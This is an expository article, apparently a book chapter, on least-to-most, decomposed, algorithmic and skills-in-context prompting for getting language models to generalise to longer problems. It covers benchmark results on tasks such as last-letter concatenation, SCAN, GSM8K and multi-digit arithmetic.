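A chain-of-thought exemplar shows how to solve one small problem, and the model has to infer how to extend the solution to larger ones. Least-to-most prompting, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2022, adds exemplars that show how to do this. The model first breaks the question into a series of smaller problems, then solves them in order, adding each answer to the prompt for the next. Both stages use in-context learning. The name comes from educational psychology, where it refers to teaching a skill through a graded series of prompts.

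### A four-word list, step by step

One test list is "worm, jackson, widow, car", and the right answer is "mnwr". The model first receives a decomposition prompt, which shows "think, machine, learning" broken into "think", then "think, machine", then the full list. It breaks up the test list the same way, into sublists that each contain one more word than the last.

The model then answers a question about each sublist in turn, starting with the first two words. The prompt for this stage has two exemplars. The first shows how to solve "think, machine" from scratch by joining the last letters, "k" and "e", into "ke". The second shows how to solve "think, machine, learning" by taking the earlier answer, "ke", and adding the "g" from the end of "learning" to get "keg". In programming terms, the first exemplar is a base case, a problem small enough to solve outright. The second is a recursive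 step, which uses the answer to one problem to solve the next size up, so together they cover a list of any length.

| Question | Answer carried over | New work | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| worm, jackson | none | find "m" and "n", join them | mn |
| worm, jackson, widow | mn | find "w", add it | mnw |
| worm, jackson, widow, car | mnw | find "r", add it | mnwr |

This takes four calls to the model, one to split the list and three to solve it. A list of twelve words takes twelve calls. Every solved sublist stays in the prompt, so after the first few questions the model always has a worked example one word shorter than the list it has to solve. The human-written exemplars still stop at three words, so the test is still easy-to-hard, but the model gets from three words to twelve by adding one word at a time. Joining also becomes easier, because the model adds one letter at each step instead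 of joining them all at the end.

### How well it works on longer lists

Zhou and colleagues ran the comparison on code-davinci-002, a 2022 OpenAI model, with 500 lists at each length. Their chain-of-thought prompt used the same two lists, and the only change was that the model built "keg" from scratch. They also tried chain of thought with more exemplars, using unrelated lists, to check whether least-to-most prompting did better only because its prompts were longer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

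| Prompt | Exemplars | 4 words | 6 words | 8 words | 10 words | 12 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2, 4 or 8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Chain of thought, same lists | 2 | 84.2 | 69.2 | 50.2 | 39.8 | 31.8 |
| Chain of thought, unrelated lists | 4 | 88.6 | 77.0 | 53.4 | 44.0 | 37.4 |
| Chain of thought, unrelated lists | 8 | 91.0 | 79.8 | 56.8 | 46.8 | 38.4 |
| Least-to-most | 2 | 94.0 | 88.4 | 83.0 | 76.4 | 74.0 |
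| Least-to-most | 4 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 84.6 | 80.2 | 76.6 |

Extra exemplars helped chain of thought a little, but with eight of them it still scored only 38.4 per cent on twelve-word lists, about half the least-to-most score. Zhou and colleagues point out that the eight-exemplar chain-of-thought prompt has 573 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the two-exemplar least-to-most prompt has only 123. But the 123 tokens don't include the solved sublists added to the prompt as the model works, so least-to-most uses far more text than that.

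As the input grew from four words to twelve, least-to-most accuracy fell by about 3 per cent of its previous value with each extra word, and chain-of-thought accuracy by about 11 per cent. Splitting the problem slowed the decline but did not stop it. Most of the remaining mistakes came from joining letters, because the model still has to copy a growing string correctly each time.

Splitting a problem also can't make up for skills the model lacks. With least-to-most prompting, an older model, code-davinci-001, scored 19.6 per cent on lists of four words and 0.1 per cent on lists of twelve. Text-davinci-002 did about as well as code-davinci-002 on short lists but fell to 66 per cent at twelve words, where it scored 14 per cent with chain-of-thought prompting.

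### SCAN in fourteen exemplars, or twenty-two

The most striking result was on SCAN's length split, where every test command needs at least 24 actions. For example, "jump around left thrice and walk opposite right" needs 27. The decomposition prompt leads the model to list four pieces of this command, and the full command follows as the last question.

| Question | Answer, in the shorthand the prompts use |
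|---|---|
| jump left | `"TURN_LEFT" + "JUMP"` |
| jump around left | `("TURN_LEFT" + "JUMP") * 4` |
| jump around left thrice | `("TURN_LEFT" + "JUMP") * 4 * 3` |
| walk opposite right | `"TURN_RIGHT" * 2 + "WALK"` |
| the whole command | the third answer followed by the fourth |

With least-to-most prompting, code-davinci-002 got 99.7 per cent of the length split right, making 13 errors. It scored 16.2 per cent with chain-of-thought prompting and 16.7 per cent with direct prompting. The chain-of-thought failures show why splitting the problem helped. Given "walk and walk around left thrice", the model tried to handle "walk around left thrice" in one step and wrote four repetitions of turning and walking instead of twelve. With least-to-most prompting, it would have solved "walk around left" first and then tripled the result.

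Some of the success comes from the prompt's coverage of the language. Zhou and colleagues chose the 14 exemplars that translate commands into actions to cover the meaning of every SCAN command, and the exemplars include all 13 words of the vocabulary. But the chain-of-thought prompt contained the same 14 exemplars and scored only 16.2 per cent, so coverage can't explain the difference between the two methods. The best model that Hosseini and colleagues tested also had exemplars that covered the vocabulary, and it did about as badly on unfamiliar commands.

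The decomposition prompt raises a more serious concern. It has eight exemplars of its own, which the chain-of-thought prompt didn't get, so the method used 22 exemplars in all, although the paper's abstract gives 14. One of the eight shows how to split "look around right thrice and walk", which needs 25 actions and so falls within the test set's range. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) traced much of the length split's difficulty to the phrases "around left thrice" and "around right thrice". About 80 per cent of the test commands contain one of them, but no training command does, because either phrase alone takes 24 actions. So the prompt showed the model how to split a phrase that earlier networks had failed on, although it didn't give the actions. A run without that exemplar would have been a cleaner test. On the other hand, the exemplars that give actions need at most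 eight actions each, whereas the 2017 networks trained on commands with up to 22.

The Python shorthand changes what the test measures. SCAN's length split makes problems harder by making the output longer, but `* 4 * 3` is as short as `* 4 * 2`. The model never had to write out 27 actions or keep count of them, because a script expanded its answer afterwards. Zhou and colleagues used the same shorthand in the prompts for all three methods, so it doesn't explain the gap between them. They also showed that a model could expand the expressions itself with 99.7 per cent accuracy after a few exemplars. Even so, the 99.7 per cent accuracy on SCAN itself is better evidence that the model can combine the parts of a command than that it can produce long outputs.

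The model text-davinci-002 scored much lower with a prompt that did not split problems into smaller ones. In *Induced Natural Language Rationales and Interleaved Markup Tokens Enable Extrapolation* (2022), it was given nine exemplars with written explanations and scored 30.0 per cent on 400 commands from the length split. With least-to-most prompting, the same model scored 76.0 per cent, though on a sample of only 100 commands.

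### Word problems gain less

School mathematics is a harder test of the method because word problems don't show where to split them. Zhou and colleagues tested it on GSM8K, a standard set of such problems, with a single example in the prompt. In that example, Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and the question is how many they have together. The least-to-most version first lists two questions (how many does Anna have, and how many do they have together) and then answers them. The chain-of-thought version gives the same solution without the list. Both versions use one call to the model. The table shows code-davinci-002's accuracy by the number of steps in the expected solution.

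| Steps | Least-to-most | Chain of thought | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.53 | 76.68 | −2.15 |
| 3 | 68.91 | 67.29 | +1.62 |
| 4 | 59.73 | 59.39 | +0.34 |
| 5 or more | 45.23 | 39.07 | +6.16 |
| All problems | 62.39 | 60.87 | +1.52 |

Least-to-most prompting made almost no difference on problems of up to four steps and a modest difference on longer ones. With least-to-most prompting, the model's accuracy was 39 per cent lower on problems with five or more steps than on two-step problems. With a chain of thought, it was 49 per cent lower.

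Zhou and colleagues then wrote splits by hand for the problems the method had failed on, and the model solved nearly all of them, so most of its failures came from choosing the wrong smaller questions rather than from the arithmetic. They remark that a person who can break a problem into simpler parts has in effect solved it. I think this is the main qualification on the SCAN and last-letter results, because the split in those tasks is mechanical and the model almost never got it wrong. DROP, a set of questions about passages of text, falls between those tasks and the arithmetic problems in how hard its questions are to split. On its numerical questions about American football, least-to-most prompting scored 73.4 per cent against 59.6 for chain of thought, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to most of the questions splitting in obvious ways.

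### What the method asks of the person using it

Someone has to design the split for each kind of problem. A prompt that shows how to break up mathematics problems doesn't help a model break up "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", which requires finding out when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared. The smaller problems also have to form a sequence that ends in the original question, and the model has to list them all before it solves any.

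The calls and the text also add up. The questions for a twelve-word list contain 77 words in total, because each sublist repeats the one before. In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025) object that the text often grows with the square of the problem's size, which fills the context window quickly. Skills-in-context prompting, a later alternative, avoids the extra calls by putting the skills and examples of combining them in one prompt.

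The model can translate the pieces of a SCAN command separately because "walk twice" always means the same two actions, whatever surrounds it. This doesn't always work for ordinary language. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) shows that in CFQ, the database-query test, the translation of "a art director" (the data set's own wording) depends on the rest of the sentence. CFQ also uses more than 50 types and relations, too many for one short prompt to cover.

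Dynamic least-to-most prompting has the model parse the sentence into a tree of phrases. A program then picks between 4 and 35 exemplars that match parts of the tree, from a pool of 1,000. The model translates a series of complete sentences of growing complexity, so each piece keeps its context. This reached 95 per cent on CFQ, compared with less than 91 for the best specialised system, and 99.2 per cent on COGS, a similar test that uses sentences instead of questions. The pool was about 1 per cent of CFQ's training data. A person still has to write several parsing prompts for each data set.

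### Letting the model choose the split

Several later methods let the model choose the smaller problems as it goes. In successive prompting and self-ask, which the survey *Reasoning based on symbolic and parametric knowledge bases* (2025) groups together, the model answers each sub-question before choosing the next. This suits questions where the second step depends on the answer to the first.

Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposed Prompting*, went further and gave each kind of sub-question its own prompt. In the task of joining the third letters of several words, one prompt splits the text into words, a second finds the letter at a given position, and a third joins the results. Each prompt can include many exemplars of its single skill. With exemplars of three-word strings, the system stayed close to 100 per cent on strings of four and five words, while chain-of-thought and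 least-to-most prompting scores fell.

As a control, they wrote the whole procedure out as one long chain of thought, with the same steps in the same order, and it did worse than the separate prompts. On reversing a list, the separate prompts let a weaker model handle lists longer than its exemplars by cutting them in half until the pieces were short enough, while the single chain of thought failed. So showing these models the split was not enough, and they needed each piece as a separate question.

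Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues left even the decision to split with the model. Their method asks it either to break a problem into parts or to declare the problem simple enough to solve directly. The parts go through the same choice, and the model then merges the answers. Whether this pays depends on a simple product. If *d* is the chance of splitting the problem correctly, *m* the chance of merging the answers correctly, and *a*₁ to *a*ₖ the chances of solving each of the *k* parts, then

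accuracy with splitting = *d* × *m* × *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ₖ

No factor can exceed 1, so splitting can only help if *d* × *m* is greater than the chance of solving the whole problem in one go. Suppose a model splits correctly 98 per cent of the time and merges correctly 97 per cent of the time. The product is about 0.95, so on problems the model already solves more than 95 per cent of the time, splitting lowers its accuracy even if it never gets a part wrong. The formula is too pessimistic in assuming that a mistake in any part ruins the answer, since the merging prompt encourages the model to correct mistakes and it sometimes did.

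The experiments found the crossover expected from this reasoning. With Llama 3 70B and 100 problems per size, recursive splitting beat least-to-most prompting at joining letters only on long lists, starting somewhere between 20 and 50 words. When the exemplars came from unrelated tasks and so didn't show the model how to split this one, recursive splitting overtook chain of thought between 10 and 20 words. These comparisons gave the rival methods several attempts per question to even out the amount of computation.

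How much a model can do without human help depends on the problem. In *Can LLM Find the Green Circle?*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) asked a model to find an object in a grid from a description. Chain-of-thought accuracy fell from 95.8 per cent on the simplest descriptions to 19.0 per cent on the hardest, which had more relative clauses. They then had GPT-4 propose sub-questions and write a small program for each kind, with people checking both, and accuracy on the hardest descriptions rose to 98.6 per cent. Most of that gain came from running code, because a model that wrote its own program without the human-checked split reached 97.8 per cent. The split mattered when the relative clauses took a form absent from the exemplars, where accuracy was 95.8 per cent with it and 4.8 per cent without it. An attempt to automate the process with one program for the entire question failed its checks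 all five times.

### Do current models split problems unprompted?

A chain of thought already splits a problem, since each step handles part of it. The survey *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025) calls this implicit decomposition, in contrast to the explicit list of smaller problems in least-to-most prompting. It warns that splits chosen by the model can be unstable or poor. Reasoning models sometimes make such lists. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) reports that researchers who label behaviour in these models' chains of thought use "subgoal setting" as one of four standard categories, along with checking, backtracking and working backwards from the goal.

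If a model splits problems well on its own, giving it a split should not help. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, using 1,433 factual questions such as "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital city?" The split for that question is to list the founding members, find their capitals, and pick the northernmost. People checked every split. The models answered from memory in one of three ways: directly, with all the sub-questions in one prompt, or with one sub-question per call. The table gives results on two of the six question sets, in percentage points.

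| Model | Bamboogle, direct | All at once | One per call | MuSiQue, direct | All at once | One per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.3 | +18.5 | +26.7 | 9.2 | +7.0 | +7.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 31.7 | +26.8 | +29.3 | 23.0 | +2.8 | +3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.5 | +26.8 | +22.8 | 24.5 | +9.6 | +6.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.6 | +3.2 | +2.4 | 53.9 | +0.4 | −7.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4 | +1.6 | +1.5 | 47.5 | +5.0 | −2.0 |

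Showing the split helped models of up to about 70 billion parameters a lot on Bamboogle, while the leading models of 2025 gained little or did worse. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the larger models have already learned the necessary chains of reasoning. That fits Bamboogle, but on MuSiQue GPT-5.1 had 46 points left to gain and a correct split added only 0.4. Missing knowledge is at least as likely an explanation there, because a split can't supply a fact the model doesn't know. The comparison also favours the split for small models, because the prompts with all the sub-questions included worked examples and the direct prompts didn't. GPT-5.1 could also reason before answering even when the prompt asked for a direct answer.

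Smaller reasoning models still fail to break problems down in some settings. In *D-CORE*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) sampled 20 answers per question from Qwen3-8B and sorted the steps in its reasoning by type. On tasks that required calling outside software over several turns of conversation, the model rarely broke the task down and spent much of its reasoning second-guessing itself. It broke tasks down more often in mathematics and single-turn tasks. Accuracy fell as the researchers added subtasks to a question, but a least-to-most style prompt, which made the model plan and then carry out each part, brought large improvements. They then trained the model to break tasks down, and added a second stage of training meant to restore its ability to reflect. Together, the two stages raised its score on the multi-turn tasks from 33.0 to 63.8 per cent.

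The kind of training seems to matter. *Zipping the Thought* (2026) trained models to apply a long series of functions to a starting value, using worked solutions in which every step applied two functions. The training problems had 8, 16 or 24 functions, and the test problems had an odd number between 25 and 103, so pairs alone could not solve them. The models scored near chance because they had not learned to split a pair into two single steps. After reinforcement learning on problems with an odd number of functions, in which the models tried their own solutions and were rewarded for right answers, they could solve most of these problems. They may have gone back to single steps at first, and later settled on pairs plus a single step for the leftover function.

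## Does it help to spell out every step?

Least-to-most prompting gives a model the right sequence of smaller problems, but the model still has to infer from the exemplars how to solve each one, and a few exemplars usually fit more than one rule. In the earlier example, 182 + 376, the units carry 0, the tens carry 1 and the hundreds carry 0. The intended rule is that a column carries 1 when its total is 10 or more, but these three columns also fit the rule that a column carries when one digit is odd and the other even, or that the second column always carries. A model that inferred the odd-and-even rule would get this sum right but 9 + 9 wrong.

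Hattie Zhou, Nova and colleagues used this sum in 2022 to explain why worked steps often fail on longer numbers. (Their example of a wrong rule, that two even digits produce a carry, doesn't fit the sum, because 2 + 6 produces no carry, but their argument still holds.) Their remedy was algorithmic prompting, which means writing out every operation in a worked example, with enough explanation that only the intended procedure fits it.

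The same ambiguity affects training, since a scratchpad line such as "7+6+0=3" doesn't state that the 0 is the carry from the previous column. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) found that models trained to quote the relevant rule at each step did much better on longer additions than models trained on scratchpads or on bare answers. With this method, GPT-3.5 needed 100 training examples to reach 12 digits, while Llama 2 7B needed 150,000 to reach nine.

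Without written steps, a model also has to produce the first digit of a sum before it has added the columns to the right. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), models look ahead only one digit, which is enough for most sums but not for 238 + 467. The hundreds add up to 6 and the tens to 9, so the first digit is 7 if the units carry and 6 if they don't. The units do carry (8 + 7 = 15), so the answer is 705, but a model that checks only the tens can't determine this.

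### An addition with nothing left out

The algorithmic prompt treats each number as a list of digits. At every step the model copies out the digits it has not yet used, takes the last one from each list, and adds them to the carry. Two small calculations follow. If *s* is the column's total, the answer digit is *s* mod 10 (the remainder after dividing by 10), and the new carry is (*s* − *s* mod 10) ÷ 10. In this format, 182 + 376 looks like this:

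| Digits left, first number | Digits left, second number | Carry | Total | Answer digit | New carry | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 8, 2 | 3, 7, 6 | 0 | 2 + 6 + 0 = 8 | 8 | (8 − 8) ÷ 10 = 0 | 8 |
| 1, 8 | 3, 7 | 0 | 8 + 7 + 0 = 15 | 5 | (15 − 5) ÷ 10 = 1 | 5, 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 | 5 | (5 − 5) ÷ 10 = 0 | 5, 5, 8 |

No digits remain and the carry is 0, so the model stops and gives 5, 5, 8. The model now uses an equation to calculate the carry from the total, which rules out both the odd-and-even rule and the second-column rule. A scratchpad for the same sum lists the remaining digits, the answer so far and the carry, but not the total of 15 that produced the carry.

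The prompt contains three exemplars. The two numbers are equally long in 128 + 367, the first is longer in 9980 + 29, and the second is longer in 802 + 7145. The sum 9980 + 29 also ends with a leftover carry, which adds a fifth digit to the answer. So the exemplars cover the cases that the procedure has to handle at any length, much as the SCAN exemplars covered the meaning of every command.

Each step recopies both lists and the answer so far, so the text grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. Hattie Zhou and colleagues stopped their tests at 19 digits because the model they used, code-davinci-002, could process only 8,000 tokens at once.

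### How far the procedure carried

The addition test had about 2,000 questions, spread evenly over answers of 2 to 19 digits. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at one long length for each task. The last column gives the best result from a simpler prompt, which was direct prompting for addition and subtraction and chain-of-thought prompting for multiplication.

| Task | Longest exemplar, in digits | Test length | Algorithmic prompt | Best simpler prompt |
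|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 5 | 19 | 90.5 | 9.5 |
| Subtraction | 5 | 14 | 65.6 | 16.7 |
| Multiplication | 6 | 7 | 79.7 | 5.5 |
| Parity | 8 | 20 | 95.0 | 50.0 |

Addition is the strongest result, because the test answers were nearly four times as long as any in the exemplars. Multiplication gives weaker evidence of generalisation to larger problems, because its test answers were only one digit longer than the longest in the exemplars and one of the two numbers was always below 1,000. On parity, accuracy with the simpler prompts fell to chance by about five digits, while accuracy with the algorithmic prompt stayed at around 80 per cent on lists of up to 30.

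Subtraction is harder partly because it takes two passes over the digits. For 483 − 389, the model first subtracts column by column and gets 1, 0 and −6. It then works from right to left, borrowing to remove the negative digits. Borrowing 1 from the 0 turns the −6 into 4 and the 0 into −1. Borrowing 1 from the leading 1 turns the −1 into 9 and the leading 1 into 0. The answer is 094. An *n*-digit subtraction therefore takes 2*n* steps, compared with *n* for an addition.

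Without written steps, the model could multiply a one-digit number by a number of up to three digits, but its accuracy dropped sharply beyond that. The multiplication prompt therefore explains how to cut a long number into groups of at most three digits, multiply each group and add the results. The exemplars cut a number only once, yet the model cut longer numbers several times. Hattie Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the prompt's explanation in words.

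The published error rates imply that about 78 addition answers, or 4 per cent of the whole test, were still wrong. In more than half of those, the model miscopied the unused digits of the second number. It never made a mistake when adding two digits and a carry. Most errors came in the early steps, where the lists are longest, and not in the late steps that go beyond the length of the exemplars.

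### Which details mattered

Hattie Zhou and colleagues then removed details from the prompt one at a time. Accuracy on long sums dropped considerably when they kept the total of each column but left out the equation for the carry, so that the line went straight from "8+7+0=15" to a carry of 1. Accuracy also fell when the prompt did not recopy the unused digits and the model had to find the right digit in the original number at each step. Picking out the seventh digit of a long number is an unusual operation, and its difficulty changes with the position, whereas taking the last item of a list is the same at every step.

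A plain scratchpad prompt did extremely badly, but adding the column totals and a few other details improved it greatly. The researchers suggest that the scratchpad was rigid enough to pull the model away from sums it had memorised, but not clear enough to show it the rule. Length alone doesn't explain the difference between prompts. On a mixture of addition and subtraction, the researchers added question-and-answer pairs to a direct prompt until it was as long as the algorithmic prompt, and it did no better than with six pairs.

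The wording of the prompt mattered as well as the calculations. Accuracy fell slightly when the prompt contained only symbols and the keywords "Len" and "Max", and fell further when the meaningless strings "VBZ" and "UXO" replaced those keywords. It fell a lot when the keywords were "Str" and "Min", which mean something else in programming. So the model interpreted the procedure partly through what it had learned in pretraining.

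Explaining the steps in words alone is not enough. One of the simpler prompts described column addition fully, including when to carry, but contained no worked sum, and the model's accuracy declined as the numbers grew. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for newer models. Twelve models scored between 73.8 and 99.8 per cent on sums with numbers of up to 20 digits, and adding the rules of addition to the prompt lowered accuracy by 29 per cent.

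Yan and colleagues argue that the models match patterns and have not learned the rule. Some models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered *a* + *b* correctly but *b* + *a* wrongly for about a fifth of the pairs. Many models did worse on numbers of four to six digits than on numbers of eight to ten, whereas accuracy would only fall with length if a model had the same small chance of error at each column. When letters replaced the digits, no model scored above about 7.5 per cent. The letter test is less clear-cut, because a solver also has to look up each letter's value at every step, and the model has no memorised sums to help it. The best models have also improved a lot since 2022. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99.8 per cent of the ordinary sums right without any exemplars.

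### What happens when the exemplars are wrong

Zhou and Sedghi (2023), in *Teaching language models to reason algorithmically*, a summary for general readers, conclude from the long-addition scores that the model was executing an algorithm that doesn't depend on the input. High scores alone can't establish that, because the model might have copied the layout of the exemplars and filled it in with arithmetic learned in pretraining.

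To test this, the researchers in the 2022 study put mistakes into the steps. They changed only the second digit in the column sums, so the first step of 128 + 367 read 8 + 6 + 0 = 15 instead of 8 + 7 + 0 = 15, although the digit still appeared as 7 elsewhere in the line. When a minority of the steps contained a mistake, accuracy fell slightly. When every step contained one, it fell to nearly zero. They also found that whenever the model's final answer was right, all its intermediate steps were right too.

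If the model had copied only the layout of the exemplars, it should have kept adding correctly, but the mistakes inside the steps affected its addition. In earlier experiments the researchers cite, exemplars with shuffled answers or wrong patterns worked almost as well as correct ones. Stechly and colleagues found roughly the same with coin-flip exemplars, though the mistakes there seem to have been in the final answers.

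What the model learned from the faulty steps is less clear. The exemplars still ended in the right answers, since 8 + 6 + 0 = 15 gives the correct total for 8 + 7. A model that copied them exactly, writing the wrong digit and then the right total, would have scored well. The near-zero score suggests that the model learned a more general rule, perhaps that a column's total is one more than the actual sum.

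Language models can learn such a rule from a prompt. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave six models sums such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5 and asked for 3 + 3. All six often answered 7, and did so more often when given more examples. With eight examples, Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 followed the rule nearly perfectly. The answer that the rule required never appeared among the examples' answers, so the models could not have copied it.

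Ye and colleagues also traced the extra 1 to particular attention heads in Gemma 2 9B. With 16 exemplars, the model followed the off-by-one rule 86 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six heads with what those heads would have produced with ordinary sums, the model added normally every time. Changing six random heads had little effect. If code-davinci-002 also followed the off-by-one rule when given the faulty exemplars, all its answers would be wrong for the same reason. Comparing its answers with that rule would show whether it did, but the published comparison counts only right answers.

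Together, these experiments are good evidence against the strongest version of the copying claim, that exemplars affect only the style of the output. Because the long additions differed from the exemplars only in length, the experiments don't settle the weaker version, that a model can repeat a loop it has been shown but can't adapt it.

### Several procedures in one prompt

A prompt might teach several procedures at once, and the results depend on how similar the procedures are. Hattie Zhou and colleagues combined two exemplars of addition with four of subtraction. Accuracy on addition barely changed with subtraction in the prompt. Removing the addition exemplars made accuracy on subtraction much worse, and replacing them with two more subtraction exemplars restored it. An addition exemplar therefore helped with subtraction about as much as another subtraction exemplar did, presumably because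 the two procedures share most of their steps.

Building one procedure on another also worked. The prompt for adding several numbers contained two exemplars of ordinary addition, one that added three numbers, and one that turned a multiplication into repeated addition, such as 3 × 7 into 7 + 7 + 7. On questions whose solutions fit in the context window, this prompt did much better than one with only the exemplar of the new task.

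The researchers tested the addition procedure alongside ordinary reasoning on 108 school word problems that need only addition. They wrote the full procedure into two of the eight exemplars and used a flag in the prompt to indicate whether the model should apply it. With the flag on, the model became much worse at working out which numbers to add. They call this interference, and suggest that informal reasoning draws on pretraining while the procedure requires the model to follow fixed instructions. Asking for a short plan before the solution reduced the problem but did not remove it.

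Interference may persist even when the model doesn't carry out the long procedure itself. In one experiment, a second model did the sums, and the first only had to mark where a sum was needed. The share of solutions that the first model set up correctly still fell from 70.6 to 57.7 per cent. The test used only about 50 questions, so the fall amounts to six or seven solutions and could be chance.

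### Naming each skill

Skills-in-context prompting requires less than algorithmic prompting, which needs a complete procedure for each task. In *Skills-in-Context* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2023), the prompt begins with a short list of skills, each with a name, a description and a tiny example. For the last-letters task, one skill puts the words into a list and another takes the last letter of a word. Two exemplars follow, and each step in them names the skill it uses. The exemplar for "apple, banana" uses the first skill to make the list, then the second to get "e" from "apple" and again to get "a" from "banana".

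The table shows the percentage of correct answers on last letters. The exemplars had one or two words.

| Model | Prompt | 4 words | 8 words | 12 words | 50 words | 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | chain of thought | 58 | 30 | 20 | – | – |
| LLaMA 65B | skills-in-context | 77 | 56 | 36 | – | – |
| text-davinci-003 | chain of thought | 90 | 52 | 31 | – | – |
| text-davinci-003 | least-to-most | 94 | 87 | 80 | – | – |
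| text-davinci-003 | skills-in-context | 100 | 100 | 98 | – | – |
| ChatGPT | chain of thought | 97 | 92 | 85 | 62 | 56 |
| ChatGPT | least-to-most | 99 | 92 | 88 | 80 | 76 |
| ChatGPT | skills-in-context | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With ChatGPT, the curve is flat up to 100 words, fifty times the length of the exemplars. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the paper gives two scores for chain of thought at 12 words, 85.0 per cent in the results by length and 72.5 per cent in a comparison of human-written and model-written skills. The skills-in-context score is 100 per cent in both.

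The layout, as well as the skill names, may help explain the flat curve. The exemplars add one letter at a time to a running list, as in least-to-most prompting, and the final answer is a row of separate letters ("e a") instead of a joined string. So skills-in-context prompting, like algorithmic prompting, breaks one step that grows with the problem into many steps of the same size.

Chen and colleagues also tested sums, with exemplars of two and three digits. These are ChatGPT's scores:

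| Prompt | Addition, 5 digits | Addition, 7 digits | Multiplication, 3 digits | Multiplication, 4 digits | Multiplication, 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, four exemplars | 94.0 | 83.5 | 58.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Chain of thought | 90.0 | 80.0 | 54.5 | 13.0 | 2.0 |
| Algorithmic | 94.5 | 90.0 | 68.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| Skills-in-context | 100.0 | 100.0 | 82.0 | 72.0 | 48.5 |

Skills-in-context did best on every column, but these results may understate how well the algorithmic prompt works. It scored 90.0 per cent on seven-digit sums here, about what Hattie Zhou and colleagues got on 19-digit answers with an older model. In multiplication, even the best prompt lost accuracy quickly as the numbers got longer, and it was already making mistakes at three digits, a size the model had seen. A list of skills also helped in a much smaller test in *Large Language Models* (2026), where a model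 solved all three products of a two-digit and a three-digit number with the list and only one without it.

Weaker models gained much less. LLaMA 65B improved at every length but still reached only 36 per cent accuracy on 12-word lists and 22 per cent on seven-digit sums. Listing a skill in the prompt doesn't help much if the model can't perform it reliably, and LLaMA 65B got 17.5 per cent of two-digit sums wrong even with the skills listed.

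Chen and colleagues tested which parts of the prompt mattered on a task in which the model must pick numbers from a list so that no two are neighbours and the total is as large as possible. In 2, 5, 1, 4, the best choice is 5 and 4. With lists of eight numbers, the full prompt scored 98 per cent. Without the opening list of skills it scored 94, and without the skill names in the steps it scored 82. Chain of thought scored 72. The paper attributes these scores to ChatGPT, but the 98 and the 72 match its full results for GPT-4, while those for ChatGPT are 92.0 and 55.5. Whichever model was used, most of the benefit came from naming the skill at each step, and the opening list added little.

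The exemplars can also name skills that the list leaves out. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4 drew about a quarter of the skills it named from its own knowledge. A model asked for part of the area of a triangle with sides 13, 14 and 15 used the angle bisector theorem and Heron's formula, neither of which was in the prompt. But the overall gain was modest, with GPT-4 scoring 56.4 per cent, against 50.3 with a prompt made of especially long chains of thought. As with least-to-most prompting on school problems, the method helps most where a short list of skills covers the whole task.

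### When exemplars of single skills get in the way

Skills-in-context prompting always includes exemplars of the combined task. Xu, Shi and Liang (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?*, tested what happens without them. They invented small tasks with arbitrary symbols, so that the tasks could not have appeared in the training data. For instance, an asterisk before a word means "write it in capitals", and brackets around two words mean "swap them". The models were given ten exemplars in total, either of the two single skills or of the combination. These are the scores of Llama 2 70B.

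| Combined task | Example | First skill alone | Second skill alone | Combined, after exemplars of single skills | Combined, after exemplars of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals and add one | `684 cat` → `685 CAT` | 99 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Capitals and swap | `( * bell * ford )` → `FORD BELL` | 100 | 100 | 37 | 100 |
| Swap and past tense | – | 100 | 99 | 62 | 98 |
| Swap and opposites | – | 100 | 65 | 0 | 37 |

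In the first task, the two skills apply to different parts of the input, and the model combined them without help. In the others, the second skill has to work on the output of the first, and the model often failed even though it had nearly mastered one or both skills. Larger models did better on tasks of the first kind but generally not on the others.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, then mixed exemplars of single skills and exemplars of their combination in one prompt, in random order. They tested 12 open models of up to 70 billion parameters on the same tasks. More exemplars of the combination raised accuracy, but more exemplars of the single skills lowered it. Going from 2 to 30 exemplars of each skill lowered LLaMA 13B's average accuracy by 7.5 per cent. Hattie Zhou and colleagues found the opposite with addition.

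Liu and colleagues found that when a model answered wrongly, it had often applied only one of the two skills. This happened more often when the prompt contained more exemplars of that skill, as if the model picked an exemplar that looked like the question and did the same thing. The model relied mostly on the symbols to make this match. When the combined task used different symbols from the single skills, adding single-skill exemplars made almost no difference. In the middle layers of Mistral 7B, the attention patterns for combined questions were about as similar to those for single-skill questions as to one another, so the network apparently did not distinguish between the two kinds of question.

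Adding a chain of thought to the combined exemplars did not fix this. In one task, an asterisk means "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash sign means "swap the words". Given "Grow Respect" with both symbols, the model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect" as its first step. In the second step it should only have swapped the words, but it also reversed their meanings again, giving "Respect Grow". It had matched this step to the wrong exemplars.

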